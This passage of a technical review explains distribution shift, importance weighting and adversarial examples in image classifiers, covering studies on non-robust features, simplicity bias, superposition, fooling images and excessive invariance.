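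Weighting can even make a classifier less accurate. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. The classifier must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. An unweighted fit sets the threshold at 0.7. If all deployment inputs lie above 0.9 and have label 1, the unweighted fit misclassifies all of them, while a weighted fit moves the threshold to 1 and classifies them all correctly. If the deployment inputs have label 0 instead, the unweighted fit is always right and the weighted fit is always wrong. Covariate shift allows both cases if training and deployment inputs above 0.9 alternate like the odd and even points.

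Giving the missing points a tiny probability in training does not solve the problem, because a sample of realistic size would still miss them. Photographs pose a similar problem, since there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible CIFAR-sized images and the same one almost never appears in both training and deployment. Assuming that an image's label stays fixed therefore helps little unless similar images also have similar labels. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under strong assumptions relating the two distributions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled.

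### Networks that fit every training example

A large network often classifies every training example correctly, so importance weights have little effect on its training error. Suppose such a network correctly classifies all 100 B examples in training but misclassifies 30% of new ones. Giving each B example a weight of seven still leaves the training error at zero, because there are no training errors to multiply.

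Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but their effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. When the predictions for each weighting were decided by majority vote over nine runs, different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for single runs with the same weighting. The experiment used class weights, which are used for label shift, but the explanation applies equally to weights on inputs.

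With the usual training loss, a correctly classified example contributes about e^(−sm). Its margin m measures how far it is on the correct side of the boundary, and s is the overall scale of the network's outputs. Multiplying by a weight w gives

w · e^(−sm) = e^(−s(m − ln(w)/s))

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln(w)/s. Once the network has fitted every example, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing s. For a weight of 256, the reduction is 0.55 when s is 10, but only 0.0055 when s is 1,000. Byrd and Lipton drew on earlier proofs that linear networks approach the boundary with the largest margin, which depends on where the examples are and not on their weights.

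Their other results mostly fit this explanation. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so limits s, restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not. Leaving examples out of the training set also had a lasting effect, unlike reducing their weights. Weights can still matter in short training runs, because their effect can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language network BERT with extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas people usually train it on a new task for three or four.

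Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a formal theory of this fading. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced it to the loss function rather than the number of parameters. If the loss falls as a power of the margin, (sm)^(−α), where s scales the margin m, a weight of w has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/α), however large s becomes. They proved that such losses have an advantage in a linear model under label shift. However, a weight can have a lasting effect on the decision boundary without improving predictions on rare inputs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also reports that class weights have an effect early in training, but its test on covariate shift was inconclusive,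 possibly because the data were unsuitable.

### Measuring covariate and concept shift

The odd and even points also illustrate a problem with the definition of concept shift. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) point out that the training distribution does not determine label probabilities for inputs that never occur in it. There is therefore no definite answer to whether the labels of such inputs have changed.

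Their solution uses optimal transport, which pairs training inputs with deployment inputs so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. A small extra term makes the pairing unique. Covariate shift is then essentially the average distance between partners, and concept shift is the average difference between their labels. If the odd points have the label 0 and the even points 1, the older definition calls this pure covariate shift. Chen and Xia's calls it almost entirely concept shift, because neighbouring points have opposite labels. Their bound is

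ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + L_h · L′ · (covariate shift) + L · (concept shift)

where L_h is the model's Lipschitz constant, its greatest steepness, and L and L′ are similar constants for the loss.

Adversarial examples make this bound uninformative when distances are measured in pixels. Suppose a change with an L2 length of 1.74, the most that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10, lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.05. Then L_h is at least 0.52. With absolute error as the loss, L′ is 1, so a natural shift with an average distance of 2, or about 9 brightness steps per value, adds more than 100 percentage points to the bound. A network's sensitivity to small changes weakens the theorem's guarantee for natural shifts, but it does not prove that the network will fail on them.

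For images, Chen and Xia instead measured distances in the network's last internal layer, which is followed only by a linear classifier. On PACS, a collection of objects in different visual styles, the bound was loose but followed the same trend as the test error. They also studied a competition to predict enzyme stability, in which thousands of entrants had struggled with unfamiliar enzyme families, and attributed the failure mainly to concept shift. The method needs labelled examples from deployment to measure concept shift, so it can diagnose a failure but cannot rule one out in advance.

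### Deep regression under shift

Other recent theorems assume that the true function is smooth, which lets a learner draw conclusions about unseen inputs from nearby examples. Kengne and Mossa Ockegna (2026), in *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift*, proved that deep networks can then reach, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible rate at which squared error falls with n examples:

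n^(−2s/(2s+d))

The symbol s now denotes the smoothness of the function, and d is the number of input dimensions. If the importance weights are bounded, both weighted and unweighted networks achieve this rate. If the weights are unbounded but very large ones are rare enough, the weighted network still achieves it, but the theory no longer guarantees that the unweighted network does.

In practice the learner has to estimate the weights and cap the largest ones. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that a cap can remove very little weight. If the weights' upper tail falls off like a bell curve with a spread of 1 and N = 1,000,000, a cap of about 27 removes at most 10⁻¹⁸ of the average weight.

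The number of dimensions is a greater obstacle. With s = 1, halving the error takes 64 times as many examples in 10 dimensions, but 2¹⁵³⁷ times as many in CIFAR-10's 3,072. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore proposes learning a shorter description of each input and computing the weights from that. If the description keeps everything needed to predict the label, the rate depends on the description's length instead of the input's. The method had the highest mean accuracy of four variants across six datasets. However, it is impossible to tell from training data whether the description has discarded something that matters only for inputs like type C.

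### Guarantees with and without overlap

If no input is more than Γ times as common in deployment as in training, every importance weight is at most Γ, so the expected loss can rise at most Γ-fold. In the worked example Γ is 7, so the first network's error rate can rise from 4.8% to at most 33.6% in deployment. The Γ-fold bound holds for any model, and in this example it is much tighter than the limit of 64.8% plus λ. It gives little protection against an attacker, who can make Γ enormous by repeatedly sending one misclassified picture.

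A guarantee for deployment inputs that never occur in training needs information beyond the training data, such as a known form for the true function, a limit on how fast it changes, or labels from deployment. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed training on a weighted sum of the errors in the two settings, and showed that the divergence between the settings matters less as the deployment examples receive more weight. Labelling 100 random inputs of type C would give an estimate of a network's error rate on them with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which no reweighting of A and B could do.

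## Experiments on the features networks learn

The trade-off theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to synthetic data in which many weak features predict the class and an attacker can reverse all of them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in real photographs. They used ordinary training but changed the training images to test whether the data alone could make a network more or less robust.

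### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with a label y of 1 or −1, and scale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

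It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

Δ is the set of changes within the perturbation budget. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but fails the second condition.

For a linear feature f(x) = w·x, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can lower y · f(x) by ε‖w‖, so the feature's usefulness falls from ρ to ρ − ε‖w‖. If ρ and ε are both 0.5, a feature whose w has length 0.2 keeps a usefulness of 0.4, but one whose w has length 4 falls to −1.5 and points to the wrong class. Since every feature has a variance of 1, a w of length 4 means that images typically vary by only 0.25 in that direction. Non-robust linear features are therefore directions in which images vary very little, but the variation predicts their class.

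In this framework, a classifier is a weighted sum of features. Ordinary training weights each feature by how useful it is, regardless of whether an attacker can reverse it.

### The robustified training set

If non-robust features cause adversarial examples, then removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Let g(x) be the outputs of its last internal layer for an image x. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent to solve

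minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

The result, x_r, received the label of x. For example, if x is a dog and the starting image is a ship, then after 1,000 steps the robust network responds to the altered ship much as it does to the dog. Any remaining features of the ship cannot help predict the label, because the starting image was chosen at random.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they made another training set by the same procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

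| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered by a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered by an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network on suitable images, which rules out any theory that it can never do so. The result also held when the new network had a different design from the filter, so the images did not simply encode the filter's parameters. But the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and later work has focused on that gap.

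### The training set that looks mislabelled

The converse experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled the image with that class. For CIFAR-10, they limited each change to an L2 norm of 0.5. To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels.

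In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they shifted every class to the next on the list, so all the dogs were labeled "frog" and all the cats "deer". They trained new networks on each set and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels. The ImageNet figures are for nine broad animal classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
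| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted labels make a harder test because a network that learned what people see in those images would call every dog in the test set a frog and get almost nothing right. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the altered images with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, so the new network mostly learned the visible objects.

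The random labels are weaker evidence because a small change towards "cat" may also make the image slightly more cat-like in ways that people could see if the change were larger. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-label set, but only 6.81% when trained on the shifted-label set. Guessing gives 10%, so leaked robust features do not explain the shifted-label result.

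Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection: a network can learn from wrong labels even if nobody alters the images. Wallace trained a network briefly, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and collected the 18,768 training images that it misclassified. A new network trained only on those images, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, reached 49.7% on the test set. Wrong answers carry information about the network that gave them. For example, it may have called a horse a frog because the background was green, as in many frog images. This makes learning from errors less surprising in general, but it does not explain the shifted-label result, where the labels follow mechanically from the true classes and contain no information about any network. The network in that experiment must have learned about the correct classes from the small changes to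 the pixels.

### Transfer and human standards of similarity

If non-robust features belong to the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, and an attack that reverses such a feature in one network will also fool others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the shifted-label set, which they had made with a ResNet-50 network. The designs that learned most from that set were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This result fits the prediction, although five designs are a small sample.

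On this account, vulnerability also depends on how people choose to measure the size of a change to an image. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes that form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread. A classifier fitted to such data in effect measures distance in standard deviations, so a change of 0.5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.25 counts as two standard deviations. Under the attacker's budget, a change of 0.5 is equally small in every direction, however much the data vary along it. They proved that the harm an attacker can do comes from this mismatch, and that for a fixed total variance the harm is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions.

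People consider ears a proper reason to answer "cat" and a faint pattern an improper one, but nothing in the images and labels includes that standard. The norm in adversarial training is a rough way of adding it. An explanation of an ordinary network's answer may therefore leave out part of what determined it if the explanation mentions only things people can see.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

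Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no such features. The attack on a network f minimises

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct class)

where the fᵢ are ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting parameters. The first term moves f towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other ten on the right one. Within a budget of 8/255, this attack reached the target class on f 98.6% of the time, but on a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded 99.6% of the time on f, and 52.1% of its examples transferred.

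Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment. A network trained on the non-transferable examples gave the correct label for 2.5% of test images and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible objects and not from the changes. With ordinary attacks the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, which means the visible objects still had more influence than in the original experiment. With a large L2 budget of 2.5, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. How much a network relies on faint features rather than visible ones evidently depends on how the experimenter changes the images.

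Nakkiran also constructed a task with no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a deep network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel altered its predictions on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

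In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the bugs would not be enough. They added that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, since the examples from which networks learn nothing also do not transfer.

Both sides are right about this, because the mislabelled training set can show only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. If half the altered images had contained useful features and the other half only quirks of one network, a new network could still have learned from the useful half. To show that non-robust features are the only cause, an experiment would have to remove them all and find no adversarial examples left. The robustified set comes closest to such a test, and many adversarial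 examples remained.

### Bugs and features at different attack sizes

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often ordinary attacks find each kind. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting parameters and averaged the copies' predictions. For each successful attack they computed

score = (change in the copies' average prediction) / (typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes)

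A score near 1 means that the other copies also put the altered image in the wrong class, so the attack has changed features they share. A score near 0 means that only the attacked network's classification has changed, and Crawford and colleagues call this an adversarial bug. The results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were as follows:

| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a score below 0.10 |
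|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Small attacks thus often exploit quirks of one network, and larger ones mostly exploit shared features. The bugs still exist at 8/255, despite the result in the last row, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed there. Nakkiran's attack found non-transferable examples at that budget for nearly every image. An attack that only follows the gradient tends to find shared features when the budget is large enough.

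Other tests suggest that these are separate weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to both kinds of altered image. Examples from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while non-transferable ones kept it 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the correct label. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's parameters change slightly, cut the share of low scores at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter shared features stayed at about 3 brightness steps, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network. Because the method reduced one weakness and not the other, this result is better evidence for two causes than a difference in scores.

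### Retests of the robustified set

Crawford and colleagues also rebuilt the robustified set, trained a network on it, and tested that network against larger changes to its inputs. It kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, while an adversarially trained network kept 83.2% and 61.6%. This shows that the robustness gained from the data alone mostly disappears under larger changes. The 2.0% does not contradict the figures from 2019, because 8/255 allows much larger changes than the L2 budgets that Ilyas and colleagues used for this test.

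Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 had a score below 0.10, so bugs appear to account for little of the gap, even though filtering the images does nothing to prevent them. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features. When they used it as the filter for a second robustified set, the images looked like their random starting images instead of the objects they were supposed to represent, as happens when the filter is an ordinary network.

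*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that filtering might fail because non-robust features respond to small patterns that are entangled with larger ones people can recognise. A picture that keeps the outline of a dog would then also keep many of the small patterns that go with it, and ordinary training can use them. If so, no training set can fully determine which features a network will learn, and an image can be divided into robust and non-robust parts only approximately.

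### Learning without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything except predicting labels. They used three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on images without labels. The network learns to recognise altered copies of the same picture in contrastive learning, to fill in hidden patches in masked image modelling, and to remove added noise in diffusion. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features the network had learned and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier fitted after the same training on natural images.

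On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, a network trained with labels on non-robust images reached 64.5% of its accuracy with natural images. The figure was 7.4% for contrastive learning and 14.1% for diffusion. With images containing robust features, it was 88.0% for training with labels, 77.5% for contrastive learning and 86.1% for diffusion. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained for different tasks, even when they had the same design.

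Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This is compatible with the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which requires only that a feature predict the label. The non-robust images also look like noise to people, and training on them may prepare a network poorly for filling in the missing parts of a photograph. But the transfer result does limit the claim that networks share non-robust features because the data contain them, since the training task also determines which patterns in the data are worth learning.

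### Shortcuts and animals in new places

Training also does not distinguish cues that will work elsewhere from cues that will not. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. In the notation used above, E[y · f(x)] is well above zero under the training distribution and close to zero, or negative, under the deployment distribution. Suppose 95% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A network that uses only the ground to classify them is right 95% of the time. If each animal is then equally likely to appear on grass or sand, the network is right half the time, though the correct label for each picture has not changed.

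A shortcut can be a robust feature. Changing pixels by a few brightness steps cannot turn a meadow into a beach, so the ground can be robustly useful as Ilyas and colleagues define it and still fail to predict the label under a natural shift. Conversely, a faint pattern that an attacker can reverse may still predict the label in images from a new camera.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested the commercial service Clarifai on photographs of cows. It tagged a cow in an Alpine pasture correctly with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for either of two pictures of cows by the sea. To measure this properly, they used images from camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when something moves. They trained a network on images from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken on other days at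 the same places and on images from nine new places in the same region.

The network's error rate was 19.06% at the training locations and 41.04% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so a change in how common each animal was probably does not explain the rise. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at training locations, although cropping should have closed most of the gap if the network's only problem had been its use of the wider background. A crop keeps some background, and lighting, camera and viewpoint also differ between locations. The experiment therefore shows that the network depended on something specific to the training locations, but not that it depended only on the scenery.

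### Simplicity bias

When several cues predict the label equally well, the data do not determine which one a network will use. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to find out which cues networks use. In one dataset, each example has 50 coordinates, and any one of them is enough to predict the label perfectly. On the first coordinate, all positive examples lie on one side of zero and all negative examples on the other, so a single threshold separates them. On each of the other 49, the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

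Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network used by shuffling the values of some coordinates among the examples, which breaks their link with the label. Shuffling the first coordinate reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all the other 49 made essentially no difference. Similarly, networks trained on pictures of a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

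This preference, called simplicity bias, can reduce accuracy. In another dataset, Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples, so a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. Networks still relied on it, although they could have reached 100% by using the complex coordinates.

Simplicity bias could contribute to both kinds of failure. A network that relies on one cue fails if that cue stops predicting the label, and an attacker has to change only that cue. In the 50-coordinate data, some examples lie 0.1 from the threshold on the first coordinate, but a boundary that used all the coordinates would be farther from them. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks solved the problem on these datasets.

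Shah and colleagues acknowledge that extending their result to photographs is a conjecture. They could rank the cues by simplicity because they had built them. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Their own rigorous treatment covers only networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity bias also complicates the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network uses any feature that helps. Two equally good cues may reduce the loss by the same amount, but the training algorithm still favors the simpler one.

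### Fragile cues without an attacker

Recent experiments examine how non-robust features affect networks when there is no attack. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.00% of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.28%. Removing fine detail reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on the first group from 100% to as little as 23.7%, but raised it on the second from zero to as much as 31.8%. Fine detail therefore seems to help the ordinary network classify some pictures and cause errors on others.

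The size of the second effect is hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues had selected pictures that the ordinary network got wrong. Any alteration could only raise its score, and some of those pictures were probably borderline. Another of their results supports this. After they cropped 2% from the edges, about a third of the pictures left the misleading group, and about as many others joined it.

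Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained only on non-robust features did much better than chance on all five, for example reaching 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%. Leaked robust features may explain some of this accuracy, as Goh found for CIFAR-10. They then tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the original images and on copies artificially corrupted with, for example, blur, noise or altered contrast. Accuracies are averaged over the classes.

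| Images | Training | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images in four of the five collections. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to the networks no longer using non-robust features, which would make those features a cause of failure under shift as well as under attack. But the adversarially trained networks also trained on altered images, while the ordinary networks had no training on these corruptions. Blur and noise also destroy fine detail directly, and a change of hospital or camera may not.

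Ilyas and colleagues reported a small result on a milder shift. They took the CIFAR-10 networks trained on images that looked mislabelled and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same ten classes. The network trained on shifted labels scored 44%, about the same as on the original test set, and the network trained on random labels scored 55%, down from 63.3%. Features that an attacker can reverse with an invisible change to an image can therefore still work fairly well on a new set of natural photographs.

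## Measurements of how networks represent features and classes

Experiments with altered training images can reveal which patterns a network learns, but not how it stores them. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, one per unit. Researchers can look for structure in these activations that would explain why small changes to an image have large effects. They can also search for images that a network confidently assigns to a class and compare them with photographs of that class.

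### Superposition

Researchers often assume that a layer represents each feature of an image, such as a curve or a floppy ear, as a direction in its activation space. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have units by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

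Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, and the activations are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. A later layer reads feature j by measuring how far the activations point along vⱼ:

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is zero only if the other features present are all at right angles to vⱼ or their effects cancel.

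For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which makes each product vᵢ · vⱼ equal to −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU units turn these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their true strength. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

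An attacker can change many features at once. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions and all the overlaps are the same size, which makes each about 0.2. Changing 99 of the features by just 0.05 each, in directions chosen so that their effects add up, shifts the measured value of the remaining feature by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1, which is enough to make an absent feature look fully present. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, with features in place of pixels.

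### Toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions when the features were common, but stored more when the features were rarer, which is called superposition. They arranged these features first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in shapes such as triangles and pentagons. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability to L2 attacks more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension.

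The example of the plane helps to explain this pattern. The most harmful L2 change to feature 1 is proportional to (1, −0.5, −0.5). The squared length of this vector is 1.5, the same as the number of features per dimension, and the squared error from a change of fixed size rises by the same factor. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

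In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the idea with four lines of evidence. First, interference could in theory explain why attacks look like noise, why they transfer, and why robust networks lose clean accuracy. Second, they trained 30 toy networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how often the features occurred. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Third, adversarial training reduced superposition in these networks. The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18, a real image classifier.

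*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies toy classifiers with a narrow middle layer. The overlaps between feature directions predict the best attack, and projected gradient descent found nearly the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weak evidence, because the networks are linear and their gradients follow almost the same formula as the prediction. The result on transfer is more informative. When correlations in the data led separately trained networks to arrange their features alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

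Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. A linear classifier with a single output uses only one direction, so nothing overlaps, but many small weights can still add up to a large error.

Superposition may also be connected to non-robust features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features and showed less superposition. The proposed explanation is that discarding non-robust features leaves fewer to store. But the design made this result likely, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2 while the attack could move the input by a distance of about 1.

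### Superposition in image networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a long list. Denser superposition should make reconstruction harder. For ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, reconstruction error fell as robustness increased. Projected gradient descent attacks also raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by altering many features.

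In this experiment, Gorton and Lewis could make ResNet18 more robust and then estimate its superposition, but they had no way to change its superposition and then measure its robustness. Superposition could therefore be a cause of the network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, or adversarial training could reduce both separately.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained conflicting results with a different measure. They calculated the share pᵢ of total activation that belongs to each direction in a sparse autoencoder, and from these shares an effective number of features:

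F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is 4 when four directions have equal shares, and about 1.2 when one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced F by up to half in the early layers but raised it up to fourfold in the deep layers. Across the experiments, F tended to fall in small networks and on hard tasks, and rise in large networks and on easy tasks.

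Robustness and superposition can therefore increase together, which would be unexpected if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. However, the two studies used different datasets, and both relied on sparse autoencoders, which can miss features or split one into several. The toy models show that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but how much it contributes to them in real networks remains unknown.

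### Fooling images

An attacker can also start without a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images that people cannot recognise but networks classify with high confidence. For each class, their program kept the image to which the network had given the highest probability so far. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random, and stored the altered version for every class in which it scored higher than the current image.

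One version of the program altered pixels directly and produced images like television static. The other altered a formula that generates the picture and produced patterns with symmetry and repetition. On a digit classifier, both kinds of image reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 rounds. On AlexNet, the static images reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though confidence exceeded 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

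The patterns often contained some of the features that distinguish a class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Training rewards a network for telling its classes apart, and a few such features may be enough to do that. The network must also divide all its probability among the classes, even when none fits. Nguyen and colleagues gave the digit classifier an extra class for fooling images and retrained it, but evolution still produced new images that fooled it, even after they repeated the process many times.

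Fooling images show that high confidence is poor evidence that an input resembles the training data. They do not fit the usual definitions of covariate shift or adversarial examples, because both definitions assume that each input has a correct label among the classes.

### Large changes that leave the answer the same

Networks can also fail to respond to changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) altered the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. They call this excessive invariance and attribute it partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. Shah and colleagues' networks that read a digit and ignored the vehicle below it had the same weakness.

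*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that networks adversarially trained to resist small changes are more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter an image's true class but not the network's prediction. A likely reason is that adversarial training keeps the original label on altered images even when they now belong to another class, so the network learns to ignore the difference.

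Reversing the usual attack is another way to look for such failures. The attacker lowers the loss for the correct class while keeping the image at least a set distance from the original. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With changes of about 80 brightness steps, the attacked network still gave the original label for 65% to 91% of images, depending on the method. Other networks did so for fewer than 5%.

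In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) measured the resulting gap between people and a CIFAR-10 network. In a pilot study, five people classified the altered images and copies with random noise of the same L2 norm.

| L2 distance from the original | Network, altered images | People, altered images | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
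| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% |

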